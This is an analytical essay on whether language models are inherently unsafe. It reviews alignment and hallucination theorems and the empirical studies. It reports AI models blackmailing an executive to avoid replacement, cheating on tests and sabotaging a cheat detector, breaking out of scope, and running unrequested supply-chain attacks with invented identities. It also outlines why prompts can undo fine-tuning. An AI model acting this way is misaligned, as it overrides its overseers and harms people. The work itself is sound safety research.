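LeCun holds that some prompt can always revive a behaviour that fine-tuning has made unlikely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved something close to this. They rate every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average rating of what it writes. They then treat the model as a mixture of two imaginary writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

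P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities the bad and good writers would give it, and α is the bad writer's share before anyone types a prompt.

The theorem requires α to be greater than zero. The bad writer's average rating must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two writers must also remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence by the bad writer multiplies the odds that he is the author by more than e^β on average, however long the text already is. The model's weights must stay fixed while people use it.

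Under these conditions, for any small number ε, some prompt brings the model's average rating below γ + ε. Its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The logarithms appear because a prompt works like evidence about who is writing. Each suitable sentence multiplies the odds that it is the bad writer, so a few sentences can be enough even when α is very small. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences if α is one in a million and 6.3 if it is one in a trillion.

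For the open Llama models they tested, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20, and α at between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Their chat model lost its good behaviour after a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. These figures are approximate because nobody can extract the two writers from a real model, so the researchers used fine-tuned stand-ins. β was about five times larger in the fine-tuned chat model than in the model before alignment. The researchers conjecture that fine-tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

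Some common defences only lengthen the prompt that an attacker needs. If the developer generates n answers and shows the user the best one, the prompt length given by the formula grows by ln(n)/β, which is about 1.4 sentences for 1,000 answers and β = 5. Under some further assumptions, fixed instructions at the start of every conversation lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their length.

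The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that has a positive probability, but the premises require more than that. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an insult in each sentence, regardless of what came before, then insults have a positive probability, yet no prompt can make them more likely. This model does not contain a bad writer with a fixed share, because the chance of a long run of insults shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Nazeri and colleagues observe that an aligned model's chance of giving a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. That is a good reason to expect occasional bad answers, but it does not show that a model contains a persistent bad writer.

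The theorem concerns safety more directly than most, since attackers try to bring out bad behaviour. But a model with no dangerous knowledge could still score −1 for rudeness, and the experiments measured only agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, which may not be enough to produce a long set of instructions or complete a task with many steps.

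A developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by removing the bad component completely, or by limiting prompts to fewer sentences than an attacker needs, though a limit of three or four sentences would make most products useless. A developer can also intervene inside the model as it runs. Tran and colleagues check the model's internal state at each token and adjust it when a learned classifier predicts unsafe text. Their method made attacks much less successful in tests on four families of models. Wolf's theorem does not cover such methods, so it does not show whether they can succeed. It also does not apply to a bank that refuses large payments, because it concerns what a model writes, not what other machines do in response.

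### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that certain calibrated models must produce hallucinations even if their training text contains no errors. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

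The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, that nobody could work out from other facts. It also applies only if false statements of the same kind greatly outnumber true ones and the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement much more likely than another.

Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20% of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. So about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be missing from the training text. A calibrated model must give these unseen birthdays about 20% of its probability. But it has no information about the right dates, so it will get about 364 in 365 of them wrong, and roughly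 19.9% of all the birthdays it states will be false.

The provable rate is slightly lower, because the share of facts seen once is only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers questions as well as free text. For N training examples, it subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the 20%. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, at least 18% of the model's answers would be false. The 2023 formula cannot establish this at the same level of confidence, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that ratio is 1/364, so the formula subtracts 82%. It is useful only where falsehoods outnumber facts by a much larger factor, as they do for strangers' lunches.

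The theorem does not depend on predicting one token at a time. Assigning probabilities to whole documents also determines a probability for each next token, so the two are statistically equivalent. A different kind of AI that learned to match the same text equally well would hallucinate just as often. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for replacing language models with another system trained for the same purpose.

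Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that books and articles tend to appear in the training text more than once, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them. The same is probably true of most court decisions, yet a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases. The theorem also does not explain mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

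*Innovation* (2026) adds lower bounds on the hallucination rate. It also restates the earlier result that calibrated models must hallucinate if the share of facts missing from the training text exceeds an error term. In one version of the theorem, this error term grows with the amount of training text, so with enough text the bound no longer implies any hallucination.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

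Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and the 2025 paper explains why it is not. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would predict ordinary text badly, but an assistant does not need to predict text well.

The newer proof relates a base model's error rate in writing statements to a judge's error rate in classifying them as true or false. The judge sees equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each. The model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's, minus small corrections and a term for poor calibration. If the facts follow no pattern, the judge is wrong nearly half the time and the model is wrong nearly every time. A model can avoid these errors by giving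 up calibration, for example by putting all its probability on "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

Initial training pushes a model towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could improve its predictions by rescaling them. Later training may not preserve calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The premise that models are calibrated is therefore most plausible for base models, but most people use models that developers have trained further.

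Those models still hallucinate. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so training for high scores encourages guessing.

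"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer and penalising wrong answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining scores zero. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain. This would leave some questions unanswered, and a model can still be confident and wrong.

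Hallucination in the models people use thus results partly from incentives, which developers can change. It is mainly a reliability problem, because an error such as an invented birthday rarely hurts anyone, though an invented drug dose might.

### A truth chosen to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, do not assume calibration, and their theorem covers every language model that a computer can run. They call any difference between a model's answers and the right answers a hallucination, and they use a method of proof that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. A small version has three models and three yes-or-no questions:

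| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Right answers | no | yes | no |

The right answers in the last row are the opposites of the answers in bold, so each model gets at least one question wrong. The full proof does the same for an infinite list of models, including every stage of each model's training. An extension makes every model on the list get infinitely many questions wrong.

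The proof fixes the models first and then chooses a truth that contradicts them. It shows that no model can learn every possible truth, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the actual world or about the questions in a particular job. A model could also be wrong about infinitely many questions without anyone noticing, if all of them were longer than a person could type in a lifetime. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in its title. It adds that another proof of inevitable hallucination, based on programs that never finish, uses essentially the same method.

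Xu and colleagues also list tasks that language models will fail. One is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 1.1 quadrillion strings, so a person or an ordinary program would not finish either. A program with a learned model of the physical world would face the same limits on computing.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" acknowledges that a model can avoid hallucinating by refusing to answer, and that the theorem does not apply to a model that has help from a database or programmed rules. It concludes that, without such aids or human control, language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. This may be sensible advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, because a controller that only decides whether to close a valve does not need to learn every possible truth.

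### Rice's theorem and the universal safety check

Rice's theorem, an older result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can verify about programs. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Never sending a dangerous command is such a property.

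To see why, suppose someone had a procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it would ever send a dangerous command. Take a program Q that sends no commands, and write a new program that runs Q and then sends a dangerous command. The new program is safe exactly when Q never finishes, so the procedure would also reveal whether Q finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every such program.

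This argument is not specific to language models. It applies equally to payroll software and, if they are general programs, to the planning systems that LeCun wants to build. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to a single answer from a language model. Developers limit the length of prompts and answers, so the number of cases is finite and a tester with unlimited time could check them all, although there are far too many for real testers to check. Rice's theorem becomes relevant for an agent that can run forever with unlimited memory.

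Even when an undecidability theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that works for every program. Suppose a payment program approves at most ten requests of up to $500 each and then shuts down. Anyone who reads it can prove that it will never spend more than $5,000, whether a clerk or a language model sends the requests. An engineer can also guarantee that a program will halt by counting its steps and stopping it after a million. Similarly, Nazeri and colleagues can prove a minimum chance of harm for one model and one prompt without a method that works for all programs.

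Developers can also use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never approve one that breaks the safety rule it checks. This is a reason to design a system so that developers can prove it safe, instead of building an arbitrary system and hoping to verify it later. Rice's theorem therefore gives some support to Russell's advice to make safe AI. The theorem does not show that a more easily verified system could do the same work as a language model, or that its safety rule would cover everything people care about.

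### The best possible trade-off

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward that alignment can achieve for a given change to the original model, although its title might suggest a limit on safety. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the new model than under the original. In experiments on safety and on summarising text, choosing the best of several answers came close to the calculated limit.

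A model can be safe despite this limit. Suppose the original model answers a certain prompt harmfully 10% of the time. If a developer removes every harmful answer and keeps the rest in proportion, each remaining answer becomes 1/0.9 times as probable. The divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, which is a small change. The theorem assumes an ideal judge of answers, and a developer who had one could make the model perfectly safe on that prompt. Real developers have only imperfect judges, and improving them is much of the difficulty of alignment.

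Kalai and colleagues also cite theorems from 2024 and 2025 showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. Developers can often accept the second outcome. An agent that pays invoices does not need to be able to write every possible sentence, and a narrower range of output may make it safer.

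### What a relevant theorem would have to prove

A theorem supports the claim that language models are unsafe as a class only if it concerns serious harm, not just false birthdays or rude sentences. Its premises must also hold for the systems people use, including their filters and limits on what a model may do. And it must not apply equally to the alternative that the critic recommends. A theorem that applies to every computer program gives no reason to prefer one kind of AI to another, though it might be a reason to leave a job to people or not to do it at all.

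| Result | Serious harm | Systems as people use them | Spares the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Partly: bad behaviour, however mild | Partly: models without outside controls | Partly: it covers any text generator with the same mixture |
| Kalai and Vempala | No: false statements | No: mainly base models | No: it covers any calibrated generator |
| Xu and colleagues | No: any wrong answer | Partly: models without outside help | No: it covers any program that learns only from examples |
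| Rice's theorem | No: the lack of a universal check | Partly: programs that can run without limit | No: it covers all general programs |
| *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* | No: a trade-off that permits safety | Partly: it assumes an ideal judge | Unclear: it compares no other kind of AI |

Wolf's theorem comes closest to settling the question. It gives a good reason to distrust any developer who relies on fine-tuning alone to stop determined attackers, especially if the model could reveal something very dangerous. But it cannot show that LeCun's proposed systems would be safer than language models in general. The theorem would not apply to those systems if they checked their actions against fixed limits, but it would also not apply to a language model if its developer put the same limits around it.

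A theorem about prompt injection might have a better chance of passing. One could try to prove that any agent that receives instructions and outside text in one stream, and can move money, will let some outsider steal money after a realistic number of attempts. The proof would also have to show that an agent with separate channels for the two could do the same work without this weakness. It would then support a claim about a fairly narrow class of agents. Even this may be too much to prove, because an assistant that handles email has to act on some requests from strangers. With separate channels, it could identify which text came from outside, but not which of those requests were honest.

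## Whether failures are random or systematic

No theorem shows that language models must do serious harm, so the dispute depends on how they behave, which researchers can partly measure. Random errors suggest that a system is unreliable, and more care or repetition may fix them. If a system repeatedly errs in the same direction, as though it had the wrong goal, the fault probably lies in how its makers designed or trained it.

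### Two dosing machines

Suppose a hospital has two machines that calculate doses, and the right dose is 100 milligrams. Machine A is always off by 10 milligrams, and is equally likely to give too much or too little. Machine B always gives 10 milligrams too much. Statisticians usually square errors before averaging them, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. By this measure, both machines have a mean squared error of 100.

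If x is the dose a machine gives, t is the right dose and m is the machine's average dose, the total splits into two parts:

average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Bias is the difference between the average dose and the right one. Variance measures how widely the doses scatter around their average.

| | Average dose | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | The same after averaging 25 runs |
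|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine A** | 100 mg | 0 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| **Machine B** | 110 mg | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If staff run each machine n times and average the results before they treat anyone, Machine A's mean squared error falls to 100/n, but Machine B's stays the same.

Machine A isn't necessarily safer. If it injects each dose as soon as it calculates the amount, nobody can average the results, and an extra 10 milligrams of some drugs could kill. Machine B is also easier to repair once someone notices the fault, because staff can subtract 10. Bias also depends on the target, so Machine B would be exactly right if the doctor had wanted 110 milligrams.

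### The split applied to language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how very capable models are likely to fail. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They define a model's error-incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Machine A scores 1 and Machine B scores 0. A model's incoherence is low if it keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a question and high if it chooses a different wrong answer each time.

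The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion weights. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about risky behaviour, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally asked each model every question at least 30 times. For the programming problems, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared the result with a perfect record. Failing the same test every time counted as bias, and failing different tests on different attempts counted as variance.

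Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this result. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were still more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect, slightly reducing incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

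Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error).

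Averaging worked as it does for Machine A. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent often can't use this remedy because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, Bengio's and Yudkowsky's fears are less plausible and ordinary safety engineering matters more.

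### Limits of the incoherence measure

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a more incoherent model isn't necessarily more erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

The measure also treats an occasional but purposeful act as mostly random. If a run scores 1 when the model breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't, and p is the probability that it does, then the mean squared error is p, bias² is p², and variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is variance's share of the error, or 1 − p. A model that steals money in 10% of runs would have an incoherence of 90% because whether it steals varies from run to run, even if every theft serves the same purpose.

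Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, because a science question has a right answer and the score rewards it. They acknowledge this limit, the most important one in their study, and worry that the second kind of bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly. Bengio's argument is about badly specified objectives, so these results provide little evidence for or against it.

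The models Hägele and colleagues tested are also well behind current ones. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) described tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two OpenAI models had to take control of a simulated company's research network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, with median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders and an accidental misconfiguration that helped the attackers. Even so, an agent that loses its purpose over a long task could not have done this. The AISI results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues, who measured errors rather than successes, but they make it harder to rely on incoherence as protection against a capable model with a wrong aim.

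### Reliability and ability

Variance also matters to anyone who uses an agent repeatedly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Kapoor and Narayanan have also argued that safety is not a property of models. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

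The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. They combined the results into twelve measures under four headings:

| Dimension | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Whether repeated runs give similar results | Outcomes varied in all models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
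| **Robustness** | Whether performance survives faults and rewording | Most models coped with faults, but rewording still upset many |
| **Predictability** | Whether stated confidence matches success | Average confidence became more accurate, but models did not reliably know which answers were wrong |
| **Safety** | How often agents break constraints, and how badly | The newest models broke far fewer, and severe violations were rare |

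If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. An agent that always fails scores 1, so consistency alone doesn't measure quality. But it does distinguish an agent that always fails the same 20% of tasks and completes the rest, which an employer can plan around, from one that fails 20% of the time at random.

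Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. That score leaves out safety, because Rabanser and colleagues did not want good averages to hide rare disasters. They calculate safety separately, by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. The newest models had improved markedly on this measure, which covers only accidents during legitimate work. Their most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong.

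These findings fit the view that language models are unreliable better than the view that they are unsafe by design. However, the study deliberately excluded attackers and misaligned goals, and it warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. It also used only one kind of agent software per benchmark and used a language model to judge violations.

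### Blackmail, bad code and learned cheating

Evidence of systematic failure comes mainly from experiments that give a model a reason or an opportunity to misbehave. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. For a rate of 96%, the incoherence formula gives 4%, which means that blackmail in that scenario was almost entirely a bias.

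One objection is that the researchers built the scenario to produce blackmail, and Lynch partly agrees. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, he describes closing off the model's other options until harm looked like the best one left. He adds that nobody told the models to do harm and that they could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger says the team always made clear that this was a stress test, not normal use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was a test (6.5%). This undermines the suggestion that the models were only playing along with an obvious fiction, but it also means a low rate in a test may not carry over to real use.

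Leike reported that newer Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in such tests. The failure, like Machine B's, was therefore consistent and could be fixed once someone had found it.

Training can also produce a broad fault from a narrow cause. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users asked for it for a security class, and the harmful answers largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that deceives its users,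 not just how to write bad code.

Critics can fairly reply that no sensible developer trains a model to sabotage its users. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks that they knew were open to such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. When it was asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

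The researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and supplied the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. The most useful result was that when they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. So reinforcement learning that rewards cheating can spread misalignment, as Bengio fears, but how far depends heavily on how developers present the task.

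### Two ways to score cheating

Outside such experiments, models cheat on tests without anyone arranging it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of tasks at over 100.

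| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of Sol's ability. Their spread shows how much a measure of reliability depends on the specification. Sol was extremely reliable if the task was to pass the test, but many of the same runs were failures if the task was to do the work as the rules require. As with Machine B and the doctor who wanted 110 milligrams, the error depends on the target, and here the test rewarded a different target from the one its designers had in mind.

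The cheating was also too concentrated to be random. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its longer tasks, which means it had detected cheating in every recorded attempt at them. A behaviour that looks occasional across a whole set of tasks can occur in every attempt at the hardest ones. However, METR warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

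AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, compares five models on cybersecurity tasks. The models had to hack into simulated systems, but only within set limits, and a monitoring model looked for attempts to go beyond them. The Decoder lists the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
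| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

All five models cheated, as you would expect if the fault belonged to the whole class. But AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and it infers that training methods, including alignment training, have a large effect. The figures are lower limits, because the monitor may have missed some cheating. Asking the models would not have been a dependable way to find the missed cases, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

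AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task. The model tried to reach AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. Its persistence resembled that of the OpenAI agents given impossible tasks in July, and neither case looks like random error.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

In a test published on 28 September 2026, AISI put three OpenAI models through a simulated cybersecurity exercise and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and its targets were out of scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

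AISI tested Astra under unusual conditions: before its public release, inside a simulation, and with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something drastic. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

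AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Ambiguous instructions may therefore explain much of its behaviour, but not all of it.

The formula above gives an incoherence of about 71% for a rate of 29.2%, so most of Astra's error would count as random. Yet within a single run, Astra invented identities, used them to deceive the software's developers, and argued against accurate security reviews. Unrelated mistakes would hardly ever produce that combination. Whether Astra attacked varied from run to run, but when it did, its steps served a single goal.

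Requiring a majority vote across repeated runs would reduce harm only if the agent chose the harmful action less than half the time. Suppose a company made five independent simulated runs before each real one, and let the agent take a drastic action only if it chose that action in at least three of them. If the chance in each run were 29.2%, the company would allow the action about 15% of the time. If it were 80%, the rate for Mythos 5 in the simulation of its own incident, the company would allow the action about 94% of the time, making five runs less safe than one.

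The rise from 6.3% for Sol to 29.2% for Astra could reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to break rules, because the figures count only completed attacks. Two models that each tried in 30% of runs would produce roughly these figures if one succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and the other in nearly all of them. Astra did show more skill on the simulated company network, which it always took over and Sol never did. But skill is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often when incomplete attacks are included.

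In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol. A new model can thus be safer than its predecessor in one situation and more dangerous in another, and a developer who tests only the first situation will report progress.

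### Whether ability makes failures rarer

Models make fewer ordinary mistakes as they become more capable, but they do not become much more consistent. Purposeful rule-breaking shows no single trend. Violations fell in customer-service tasks, cheating varied without a clear pattern in AISI's comparison, and unrequested attacks rose between successive OpenAI models in one simulation and fell in another. The harm that one failure can do tends to grow with ability, because a more capable model can do things a weaker one can't, such as break into the wrong network.

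A falling rate of misbehavior may also mislead. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. To tell whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehavior, researchers need evidence from outside the tests. For example, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million past transcripts and found no incident as severe as the four it already knew about.

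Nearly all these comparisons are between finished products, which differ in size, data, training tasks and safeguards. When AISI ran seven models 122 times on its simulated networks, one model took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. This suggests that something about that model mattered, but the comparison doesn't show what it was.

Researchers could find out by training several versions of one base model. One version would only learn to imitate good answers. Three others would undergo reinforcement learning, one on tasks with flawed checks, another on the same tasks with the checks repaired, and a third on the flawed tasks followed by alignment training. The researchers would bring the versions to similar levels of ability and test them in the same situations, including impossible ones. If repairing the checks removed most of the rule-breaking, the fault would lie in the tasks. If all the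 versions with reinforcement learning broke rules much more often than the imitation-only version, that would considerably strengthen Bengio's explanation. Detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% would take about 430 runs of each version, which is affordable.

They would also have to train each version several times. Suppose a factory makes dosing machines, and half of them always give 10 milligrams too much and half always give 10 too little. Each machine has a systematic fault, but an inspector who tested only one that gives too much would wrongly conclude that the design produces overdoses. Similarly, a model may consistently pursue a wrong aim because of an accident in its own training. A claim about the class therefore requires the same kind of failure to recur when developers train again from a different random start.

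MacDiarmid and colleagues' study is a partial version of this experiment, since it varied the training instructions and kept the tasks the same. Training the largest models many times would be too expensive even for their developers. Outside researchers would have to use smaller models, which may not be capable enough to show the behaviour that worries people most.

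## Whether the proposed replacements are safe by construction

Even if repeated training runs showed that all language models develop the same dangerous fault, critics would still need a safer system that can do the same work. LeCun, Bengio, and a group of researchers who work with mathematical proofs have each proposed one. Each system is supposed to be safe by construction, meaning that its architecture rules out certain harmful actions under stated assumptions. A court that requires an alternative design would probably not accept a proposal alone.

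### Planning within limits

In his 2024 slides, LeCun promises that objective-driven AI will be "steerable and safe". The system depends on a world model, which, given the current state of the world and a possible action, predicts the next state. It tries out sequences of actions in the world model and carries out the best one that stays within its guardrails:

choose a₁, …, a_T to minimise C(s₁, …, s_T)

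subject to s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t) and g_k(s_t) ≤ 0 for every step t and every guardrail k

Here s₀ is the current state, a_t is the action at step t, and T is the number of steps in the plan. The world model is f, and s_t is the state it predicts after step t. C is the task cost, which is low when the task goes well. Each g_k is positive whenever a state breaks guardrail k. Engineers have run chemical plants much this way for decades, usually with fairly simple models of the plant. LeCun wants machines to learn f from video and other sensor data.

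Suppose a household robot has to carry a knife to a chopping board while a child plays in the kitchen. Its task cost is the time it takes, and one guardrail keeps the blade at least 0.5 metres from any person, so g is 0.5 minus the predicted distance.

| Plan | Time | Closest predicted distance | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 2 seconds | 0.2 m | No |
| Go around the table | 5 seconds | 0.9 m | Yes |
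| Put the knife down and wait | 40 seconds | 3 m | Yes |

The robot goes around the table. Telling it to hurry won't make it take the straight path, because the limit is not part of its instructions.

This works only if the guardrail is a strict limit. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, instead describes a hard-wired cost that the system adds to its other costs. Suppose the penalty is λ for each metre by which the robot breaks the limit. The straight path then has a cost of 2 + 0.3λ and the path around the table has a cost of 5, so the robot carries the knife past the child if λ is below 10. A larger penalty would prevent this, but a sufficiently urgent task could outweigh any fixed penalty.

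Even a strict limit applies only to predicted states. If the child runs towards the robot faster than the world model predicted, the blade may come too close. Engineers could require a wider margin, but to choose it they would need to know how wrong the model can be. The robot could also do harm that no guardrail covers, for example by leaving the knife on a low shelf where the child finds it an hour later.

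The planner may also exploit errors in the world model, much as a coding agent that writes thousands of programs is likely to find a flaw in its test. If the robot considers 1,000 quick but dangerous routes and the world model correctly rejects 99% of them, ten remain, and the robot will choose one of those ten if it is quicker than every safe route.

### Byrnes on the hard-wired cost

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that nobody knows what to put in the hard-wired cost. LeCun had suggested equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes objects that each would give a machine a reason to escape human control, much as fetching coffee did for Russell's imaginary robot. He says that leaving these three out would not be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell have the same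 effect.

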